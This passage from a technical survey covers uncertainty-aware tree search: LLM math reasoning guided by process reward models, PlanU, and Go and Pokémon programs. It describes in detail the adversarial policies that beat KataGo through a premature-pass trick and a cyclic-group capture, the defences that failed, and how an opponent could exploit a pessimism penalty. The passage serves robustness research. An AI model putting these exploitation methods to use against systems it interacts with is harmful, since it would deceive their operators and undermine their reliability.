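where the sum runs over the steps from t = 2 to T. If K_t rises at least in proportion to t, the bound grows only like √(T ln T), which is slower than linear.

The proof assumes that the PRM's versions are right on average, so it doesn't cover an error they share. It also requires the number of passes to keep growing, whereas the experiments started with seven at every step. For short solutions, the bound is too loose to be informative. With ε = 0.2 and K_t = t, it allows a loss of about 2.8 after ten steps, although the loss can't exceed 1.

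The proof also gives no reason to prefer a bonus to a penalty. Every candidate at a given step gets the same number of passes and therefore the same bonus, so the bonus never changes the ranking. A search that subtracted the same amount would make identical choices and have the same bound. The loss shrinks because the search averages more scores.

### Measured gains from UATS

The experiments combined five language models with three PRMs. Besides beam search, the baselines included REBASE, which also gives high-scoring candidates more continuations, and DORA, which avoids spending its budget on near-identical lines of reasoning. AIME24 is a set of harder competition problems. Averaged over all 15 combinations and budgets from 4 to 256 candidate solutions, the accuracies were:

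| Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| REBASE | 65.7% | 12.2% |
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| UATS, fixed rules | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| UATS, learned controller | 72.4% | 17.4% |

Song and colleagues report that the controller averaged 73.7% on MATH-500, but their 15 individual results average 72.4%, which reduces its lead over DORA from 4.9 points to 3.6. The controller beat every baseline in all 15 combinations on both benchmarks. The fixed rules lost to DORA in one combination on MATH-500.

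The comparison accounts for the time spent on repeated scoring. Writing a step took 571 milliseconds and scoring it once took 32, so the researchers counted 18 scores as one new step and gave every method the same budget.

Removing the uncertainty estimates in three combinations lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.1 to 6.8 points with the fixed rules and by 3.3 to 5.6 points with the controller. However, the fixed-rule version without uncertainty scored each candidate only once, so it lost the benefit of averaging as well as the information in the variance. A fairer control would average seven or more scores and ignore their spread.

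The best dropout rate also differed between PRMs, at about 0.10 for one and 0.07 for the other. A higher rate generally widens the spread of the scores without making the original PRM less accurate, so the penalty's multiplier k would have to be retuned for each PRM and dropout rate.

### Giving doubtful steps more branches

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes a different method with the same name and reports a much less encouraging result. The method trains a separate network, a process uncertainty model, to predict where the PRM's scores are unreliable. The search then generates more continuations at those steps.

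The uncertainty model predicted well on new examples that resembled its training data. But with instruction-tuned language models, the search only matched beam search. With reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, it did worse than beam search, and its results got worse as it used more computation. The proposed explanation is that search leads to text unlike the training data of both networks, so the uncertainty model fails in the same places as the PRM.

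The two results don't necessarily conflict. Song and colleagues used dropout instead of a trained uncertainty model, and they used the extra computation for scoring before dividing up the continuations. They also tested only instruction-tuned models, so their gains may not carry over to reasoning models.

Huang and colleagues observe that much of a search tree is redundant, because when a language model continues the same partial solution several times, most of the continuations are nearly identical. Their method measures how much the proposed next steps differ. If the steps are very similar, the search keeps only the best few and generates fewer continuations of each, but it uses its full budget if they vary.

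The method mainly saves computation. With Qwen3-32B using its own confidence as the evaluator, it cut the text that MCTS generated on MATH-500 by about 90%, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. With Llama 3.1 8B using a process reward model and beam search, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.0%.

A PRM can badly misjudge five near-copies of the same step or correctly score five different steps, so the variety of the proposals doesn't measure how reliable its scores are. Huang and colleagues treat the two separately, using the evaluator to choose which candidates to keep and the variety of the proposals to set how many.

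### PlanU and uncertain outcomes

*PlanU* uses MCTS and stores a distribution in the tree, but it mainly deals with chance in the environment. Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025) designed it for tasks such as stacking blocks or cooking in a simulated kitchen, where an action can fail. The language model suggests actions, and the environment supplies the outcomes and rewards.

Each action in the tree has a set of quantiles for its return, which all start at the probability that the language model assigned to the action's text. After each simulation, quantile regression moves them towards the reward plus the discounted quantiles of the next action. Each quantile's upward and downward steps differ in size, so the 20% quantile, for example, settles where about a fifth of the outcomes lie below it.

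The search then selects the action with the highest value of

average of the quantiles + c · novelty / N(a)

where c is a constant. Novelty comes from random network distillation, applied to a numerical summary of the text so that two descriptions of the same state count as one. Novelty measured this way shows what is new to the agent, not where the language model is wrong. The term is a bonus, and it shrinks as visits accumulate.

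The spread of the quantiles plays no part in the default formula. As an alternative, Deng and colleagues suggest adding the gap between the 90% and 10% quantiles. One of their own examples shows what this would do. Stock A always pays 0.9, while stock B pays 1 with a probability of 0.6 and nothing otherwise:

| Score | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average plus gap | 0.9 | 1.6 |
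| Average minus gap | 0.9 | −0.4 |

Adding the gap would make the search prefer the worse stock until another term outweighed the gap. Subtracting it would be a pessimistic rule, but PlanU doesn't include one.

RAP, an earlier MCTS method for language models, values stock B at 1 because it keeps only the most frequent outcome. PlanU learns the correct average of 0.6, but an ordinary search that averaged sampled outcomes would get the same value, so this example doesn't require a distribution.

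In a block-stacking test, Deng and colleagues made each action fail 20% of the time. They also built versions of RAP with two searches from earlier sections, Hayes and colleagues' DMCTS and Oren and colleagues' EMCTS. With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates by minimum number of steps were:

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 94.6% | 55.3% | 25.5% | 17.5% |
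| RAP with DMCTS | 97.3% | 75.0% | 42.8% | 7.0% |
| RAP with EMCTS | 94.6% | 76.3% | 41.4% | 14.0% |
| PlanU | 100% | 84.2% | 52.4% | 23.8% |

PlanU came first or tied for first at every length with all three language models tested. EMCTS normally treats uncertainty as a bonus, so its results here don't test pessimism either.

When Deng and colleagues replaced PlanU's distributions with plain means, PlanU no longer found the best plan in the harder of two cooking tasks. If that test used the default formula, which depends only on the average of the quantiles, the difference must come from how PlanU learns that average, not from any reward or penalty for spread.

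### What each search does with a doubtful step

| Method | Search | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Effect on a doubtful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Beam search | Ensemble++ | Random draw, which can help or hurt it |
| Song and colleagues | Tree search without backup | Monte Carlo dropout | More scoring if it looks promising |
| *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* | Tree search guided by a PRM | Trained uncertainty model | More branches |
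| Huang and colleagues | Beam search and MCTS | Variety of the proposed steps | Full number of branches |
| Deng and colleagues | MCTS | Novelty of the state | Bonus |

None of these studies compares a lower bound with a plain average inside the same tree search, though such a test may exist elsewhere. The closest comparison is still by Chang and colleagues, who tested the minimum against the average in robot control without using a tree.

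UATS already collects the dropout scores that such a test would need. Its last step could divide continuations among the candidates according to their average score minus k standard deviations, using the same dropout scores for every k. In the example with the calculation error, k = 1 would raise the correct step's share from 39% to 57%. In the example where the correct step is worded unusually, the same penalty would take continuations away from a step that should get more. The accuracy figures for UATS don't show which kind of mistake is more common among the candidates that matter. Even a clear win for k = 1 would support only pessimistic ranking. A test of pessimistic backup would have to run in MCTS, where the lowered scores also change the values of earlier steps.

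## When the evaluator is confidently wrong

A penalty for uncertainty is only as good as the estimate behind it, and that estimate can fail in the same positions as the score. An evaluator is confidently wrong about a position if its score is far off while its estimated uncertainty is small. Moves A and B show what happens then. As before, A scores 0.55 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and B scores 0.70 but is worth only 0.30. The table varies only the evaluator's uncertainty about B:

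| B's estimated uncertainty | k needed to reject B | B's lead over A at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | above 1 | −0.15 |
| 0.10 | above 3 | 0.05 |
| 0.06 | above 15 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | none works | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | none works | 0.21 |

If B's uncertainty is 0.06, a large enough k makes the search prefer A, but a k that large is useless in practice. At k = 15, both lower bounds are −0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.02 in uncertainty offsets 30 percentage points of winning probability. If B's uncertainty is 0.02, the penalty makes the mistake worse because it lowers A's value more than B's, and raising k widens B's lead.

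### The condition for a penalty to work

Call the better of two moves G and the worse one W, and let the error of a score be the score minus the true value. A search without a penalty prefers W when W's error exceeds G's by more than the true difference between the moves. The penalty reverses that choice if

k · (uncertainty of W − uncertainty of G) > (error of W − error of G) − (value of G − value of W)

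For B and A, the right side is (0.40 − 0) − (0.55 − 0.30) = 0.15, which is B's lead in score. The evaluator must therefore give B, the overrated move, an uncertainty more than 0.15/k higher than A's.

The uncertainties don't have to be accurate in absolute terms. Adding 0.10 to all of them changes no decision, and doubling all of them has the same effect as doubling k. But the margins have to be comparable from one position to the next, because the program uses the same k everywhere. If B's uncertainty is 0.10, the program rejects B only if k is above 3. Suppose that in another position the better move leads by 0.05 and is more uncertain by 0.04. The program rejects that move if k is above 1.25, so no single k leads to the right choice in both positions.

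If errors are normally distributed and the uncertainty is their standard deviation, an error as high as B's should occur about once in 44 positions at an uncertainty of 0.20. At 0.06, it is nearly seven standard deviations and should almost never occur. An uncertainty estimate can pass a check against these expected frequencies on a million typical positions from ordinary games and still fail on a few strange ones. A search that looks for high scores, or an opponent, may find those few.

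### Two attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that opponents can find such positions even in a program far stronger than any human. They trained Go programs, called adversaries, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It learned from games against KataGo instead of self-play, and its tree search used KataGo's network to choose the opponent's moves. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

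The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the computer rules in force gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. KataGo lost 99.9% of these games when it played without search. With search, it lost 15% at 8 visits per move and none at 32 or more. An adversary that also simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at 8 visits but 8% at 16. The opponent's reply to a premature pass ends the game immediately, so a short search finds the loss.

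Wang and colleagues then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. Repeating the training against the protected version produced a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a chain of stones that loops around and connects to itself, surrounds the loop, and captures it. Someone who has played Go for a few months might see how to save the stones. The adversary itself plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beat KataGo at every search length tested:

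| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with passing rule | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, with passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the decline from 97% is clear, so search helped.

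The adversary beat KataGo without calculating further ahead than KataGo did. It used 600 visits per move and did best with 128 to 600; more visits did not help.

Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needed in ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. They found the last position in each game from which it could still have won. KataGo's first choice was a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. These games were against an earlier adversary, which had trained only against short searches. The final adversary had trained against searches of up to 131,072 visits and set slower traps. In its games against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came 8.4 moves after the last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the games with less search. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each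 of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it chose a losing move in all five.

### Values of 99% in lost positions

KataGo's value estimates in these games were both wrong and extreme. In each of 250 games against the passing attack, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of the games. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points one move before losing by 86. In the games that the cyclic adversary won, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often a single move before the capture. In some games, the estimate fluctuated wildly before it collapsed.

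Wang and colleagues suspect that positions in these games are very unlike those in KataGo's self-play training. A neural network can still evaluate such positions well. In the passing games, the adversary's own network estimated its chance of winning at 98.6%, and the adversary won 98.8% of the games.

None of these figures measures epistemic uncertainty. A value of 99% predicts a win but doesn't indicate how reliable that prediction is, and an adversary's win rate measures how often the whole program loses. The experiments therefore show that KataGo's scores were badly wrong, but they don't show that an ensemble or a novelty measure would have reported low uncertainty in the same positions.

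Deriving an uncertainty from the value itself would be a mistake. If a player wins with probability p, the result has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 at even odds and 0.07 at 99.5%. A penalty based on this formula would be smallest for the most extreme scores, including KataGo's scores just before it lost.

### Defences up to 2024

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained the cyclic attack. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further. It won 47% of games against a defended network from May 2023 that used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games when the network used 100,000 visits.

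Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- Attack positions: KataGo's own approach of adding examples of known attacks to its training.
- Repeated rounds: KataGo learns to beat the latest adversary, a new adversary learns to beat that version of KataGo, and the cycle repeats nine times.
- A different architecture: a vision transformer replaces the convolutional network. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails on large groups.

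Freshly trained adversaries beat all of them:

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move for the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, larger loop | 4,096 | 75% |
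| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Repeated rounds | Cyclic, small group inside the loop | 4,096 | 59% |
| Repeated rounds | Cyclic, small group inside the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Repeated rounds | Cyclic, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Repeated rounds | Cyclic, many stones open to capture | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

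The gift attack is the only attack here that doesn't use a loop. KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

Each defence worked against attacks it had trained on. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training data. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days, which produced the version that won 75% of its games. Including the earlier stages, its training used 9% as much compute as KataGo's.

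The repeated rounds also weakened ordinary play. The resulting version lost 66% of its games to the undefended original when both used 4,096 visits. Finding the new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many rounds Tseng and colleagues could run.

Giving the defended program more search lowered the adversary's win rate in every case, but by very different amounts. Tseng and colleagues compared these declines with KataGo's gains from extra search against a copy of itself that searches a fixed amount. KataGo needed more extra search to make the same gain against the strongest adversaries than against its copy. The adversary's search also matters, at least up to a point. The adversary that left many stones open to capture won 13% of its games without search and 81% at the usual 600 visits.

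These results are for networks from 2022 to mid-2024, and KataGo began releasing a larger type of network in May 2024, so they can't be taken as win rates against current versions. The results show that a defence can appear to stop every known attack and still fail against a new one.

KataGo's match settings include its lower-bound rule for choosing the final move and its weighting of uncertain evaluations, though neither is a pessimistic backup. Tseng and colleagues mention that the developer switches the lower-bound rule off during self-play because it slows learning, even though it makes the program stronger in matches. The experiments don't compare games with and without these settings, but the lower bound could hardly have helped, because after tens of thousands of visits it lies very close to the average, as it did for move B.

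Nobody seems to have published a test of a pessimistic backup against this kind of adversary, though one may exist. The backup's effect would depend on the uncertainty estimate.

### What an uncertainty estimate would have to detect

An ensemble would help if its networks disagreed about the threatened loop, but the transfer experiments suggest that they might not. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program from Facebook. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had not trained against it. Programs with separate training and different architectures share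 the weakness, so the networks in an ensemble built from them could all give a score of 99%. However, these experiments measured only game results. Nobody compared the networks' scores position by position, and small differences might have been enough for an ensemble to help.

A network trained on the attack would disagree with the others, as the adversary's own network did in the passing games. But to add such a network to the ensemble, the designer must know the attack in advance, and could then add positions from the attack to the training data instead.

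Measures of novelty are more likely to help, because loops of this kind are rare in self-play. But the adversary played oddly from the start. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. If every position in the game looks unfamiliar, a novelty penalty hardly changes the ranking of moves. To change the ranking, measured novelty would have to be higher in positions where the loop is still in danger than in positions where KataGo has made it safe.

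If the uncertainty were higher for moves that ignore the danger, a very small k might be enough. Suppose KataGo can save the loop with a move that scores 0.985 with an uncertainty of 0.05, or ignore the danger with one that scores 0.990 with an uncertainty of 0.15. The search prefers the saving move once k exceeds 0.005 / 0.10 = 0.05. When all the scores are close to 1, the choice depends almost entirely on the uncertainty. This helps in a position that only looks won and does little harm in one that is won, because most moves there keep the win. KataGo also gives some credit for winning by more points, so the real threshold would be somewhat higher.

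Weak evidence suggests that caution alone can help. At one stage of its training, the adversary attacked large groups that often had no loop, and it did worse against an early KataGo network than against the strongest one. Wang and colleagues' expert found no sign that the early network evaluated the danger better. The network played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. This tendency involved no penalty or uncertainty estimate, and it did not stop the attack entirely.

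Training on known attacks could make a novelty measure less useful. After training on loops, the network still misjudges some variants, such as a larger loop or a different group inside it. A count that treats similar positions as equal would be high for these variants, so the penalty would shrink without a matching improvement in the score.

### KataGo on solved endgames

An adversary looks for errors, so its success doesn't show how a search copes with errors in positions that weren't designed to exploit it. Positions with known answers allow a direct check. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with an exact solver on Go endgames, where most of the board is settled and the players fight over the remaining points. The 22 original puzzles come from a mathematics book on Go, and White wins each by half a point with perfect play. A modified set has the same local values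 but separates the contested areas more clearly. Husna and Müller created two larger, easier sets by playing out solved games and leaving out parts of one puzzle.

They ran a weak and a strong KataGo network, with and without a short search, and counted how often the program chose a correct move. The figures are averages of five runs:

| Positions | Weak network | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network | Strong, 100 visits |
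|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified puzzles | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from solved games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 parts of one puzzle | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A search of 100 visits helped everywhere, and it helped the strong network most on the hard puzzles. Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits. The weak network kept improving and reached about 60% on the original and modified puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. Husna and Müller suggest that its choice in several of these positions depends partly on chance.

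In a modified puzzle with four winning moves, KataGo started choosing one of them at about 1,600 visits, but with a longer search that move's value fell and KataGo switched to a losing one. The average values and lower confidence bounds of the losing moves stayed high throughout, as with move B after thousands of visits.

In an original puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo made the opposite error and undervalued a winning position. White is winning, so the position's true value is 1, but the average values and lower bounds of all the moves KataGo examined stayed below 0.4. After 25,600 visits, almost every further visit went to a losing move. A pessimistic backup would lower these values even more, and it would pick the winning move only if the evaluator happened to be less uncertain about it than about the others.

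These puzzles are harder than ordinary endgames because a mistake worth a single point can lose the game. In matches against the solver with 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games started from the solved-game positions. Husna and Müller also cite a comparison of Leela Chess Zero with perfect play in chess endgames. More training and deeper search both helped a great deal, although in some positions a short search abandoned a correct move the network had proposed.

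### Short and long horizons in Pokémon battles

Search works much better with a bad evaluator when it can reach the end of the game. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) measured this in a competitive Pokémon format where each player has two creatures on the field and both players choose moves at the same time. Battles last 5 to 20 turns and involve a lot of chance. Yu's program grows a tree much as MCTS does and scores the leaves with a value network. At each decision, it computes an approximate equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) instead of averaging visits.

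For each of 33 positions late in a battle, Yu calculated a range that was certain to contain the true value. The search's values fell inside that range for every network tested, including one whose own estimates fell outside it in 79% of the positions. A search that looked only one turn ahead did not correct the networks' errors like this, and its errors rose and fell with theirs (correlations of 0.40 to 0.86).

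Early in a battle, the search could not reach the end, and the error remained. Yu compared one network's estimates for about 36,000 self-play decisions with the actual results, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1. On the first two turns, the estimates were too high by an average of 0.28, equivalent to 14 percentage points of winning probability. After the seventh turn, they were too high by only 0.01. Neither further training nor deeper search removed the early overestimate.

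The networks also failed on test positions that were certain losses. At one stage of training, their average estimate for these positions was about 0.75, when the correct value was −1. Yu retrained the value head using only the results of real games, but its estimate for these positions was still 0.22. He attributes this to self-play, which seldom reaches such positions.

The Pokémon results come from a single training run by one researcher. They also don't apply exactly to a mean backup, because an average still includes the early, inflated scores after the search has found the end of the game. The early optimism also doesn't change any decision if it raises all the options equally. With those caveats, the results agree with those from Go. KataGo's short searches defeated the passing attack, which ends the game at once, while the cyclic attack worked best when the capture was many moves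 away.

Yu's early turns would be a natural place to try a penalty, because more search doesn't fix the error there. But the penalty would change a decision only if it varied between positions.

### How an opponent could exploit the penalty

The attacks on KataGo made a bad line look good. A pessimistic program can also fail when a good line looks doubtful, and this needs no error in the scores at all. Suppose the program has a sound move worth 0.60 and a poor one worth 0.50, and the evaluator scores both correctly. It has seen few positions like those after the sound move, so the uncertainty there is 0.25, compared with 0.02 after the poor one. With k = 1:

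| Move | True value | Score | Uncertainty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Poor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The program plays the poor move and gives up ten percentage points. Any k above 0.43 has the same result.

An opponent can exploit the penalty by steering for positions where the best replies are unusual and a mediocre reply is routine. If the program also penalises uncertain replies on the opponent's turns, the opponent can make a sound move look bad by keeping strange but harmless replies available. Wang and colleagues' training method would need little change to search for such positions. The adversary learns from wins against the program as it actually plays, so it would learn to exploit the penalty if that were the easiest way to win. It could also search for positions that are both overrated and familiar, where the penalty offers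 no protection.

Errors in the uncertainty estimate can cause trouble even when no opponent is looking for them. Suppose ten moves have the same correct score, and their estimated uncertainties average 0.10 but vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.03. The search picks the move with the lowest estimated uncertainty, which averages about 0.05. Among moves with similar scores, the search therefore favours those whose uncertainty the evaluator has underestimated, which is maximisation bias again, applied to the penalty.

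Matches against ordinary opponents may not reveal such a weakness. Yu replaced the equilibrium calculation in his program with a version of UCT in which each player selects moves separately. The two versions were almost equal in direct play, with the UCT version winning 51.7% of 2,048 games. He then tested each version against an opponent that knew its strategy and hidden information and chose the best reply according to the program's own calculations. When both versions chose their moves at random in the proportions their searches had computed, that opponent won 83.6% of games against the UCT version and 49.6% against the equilibrium version. The difference came from the need to play unpredictably when both sides move at once, not from pessimism, but a pessimistic search also needs to be tested against an opponent that adapts to it.

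A designer can limit the damage by capping the penalty. If the scores are correct, the program loses at most k times the difference in uncertainty on any one move, so capping each penalty at 0.05 keeps the loss below five percentage points. In the example, the sound move then has a lower bound of 0.55 and the poor one 0.48, so the program chooses correctly. But the cap also applies when the evaluator correctly reports an uncertainty of 0.20 for move B. Move B then has a lower bound of 0.65 and move A has 0.50, so the program goes back to playing B.
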